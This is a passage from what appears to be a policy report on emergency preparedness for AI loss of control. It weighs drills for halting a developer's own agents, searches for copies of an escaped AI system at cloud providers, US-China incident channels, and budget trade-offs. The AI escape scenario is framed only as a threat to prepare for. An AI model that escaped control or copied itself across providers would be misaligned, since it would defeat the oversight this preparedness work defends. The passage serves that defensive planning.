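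China would be a difficult partner, but the players in RAND's Robot Insurgency game recognized that it was an important one. Zhang and colleagues describe some common ground. In 2024, Chinese scientists, including Andrew Yao, joined an international statement calling for institutions to prepare for AI emergencies. In April 2025, President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI, and China's AI safety framework now calls for more consensus on addressing loss of control together.

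A joint search exercise would probably reveal too much to each government about the other. The two governments could start by sending a test message between duty officers twice a year and measuring whether someone with authority replied within an hour. This would cost almost nothing and reveal very little. They could also adopt the EU code of practice's principle that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

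### Would the effort do more good elsewhere?

Some experts would rather spend the effort on prevention. Zhang and colleagues compare AI risks to fire and say they are more interested in fire-resistant building codes than in fire escapes. They want developers to test models for dangerous abilities and commit in advance to safeguards for each level of danger. If these measures worked perfectly, nobody would have to search for an escaped system. Prevention and response also require many of the same engineers, who are scarcer than funding.

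The program would not take much of their time, however. Suppose a developer sent 10 people to each four-hour drill and 30 people to a two-day functional exercise, and spent another 500 hours on planning. That would total 1,140 hours a year, or a little over half of one full-time job. Some of this work would also help with prevention, because a halt drill tests the monitoring that developers need to stop an escape before it happens.

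The case for spending the money on general cyber exercises is stronger. FEMA, CISA and the electricity industry already practice warning the public, sharing information and restoring services. AI program organizers should avoid duplicating that work, and could add the cloud shutdown to an existing cyber exercise. But ordinary cyber exercises are unlikely to test how a developer halts its own agents or searches for copies at three cloud providers, so the drills and the search exercise are worth paying for separately.

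The full-scale exercise is the hardest part to justify. It accounts for more than a third of the budget, and nobody has shown that large exercises save more lives than small ones. The program should hold the exercise only if participants have fixed the serious faults from the first two years, and otherwise spend the $22 million on fixing them.

A full-scale exercise would also take a long time to organize. DHS took about 20 months to plan TOPOFF 3. Many industry insiders told Axios in October 2026 that they expected a major AI event within six to 12 months, according to Curi. If they are right, an exercise that took as long to plan would come after the event, whereas a developer could hold its first halt drill within weeks.
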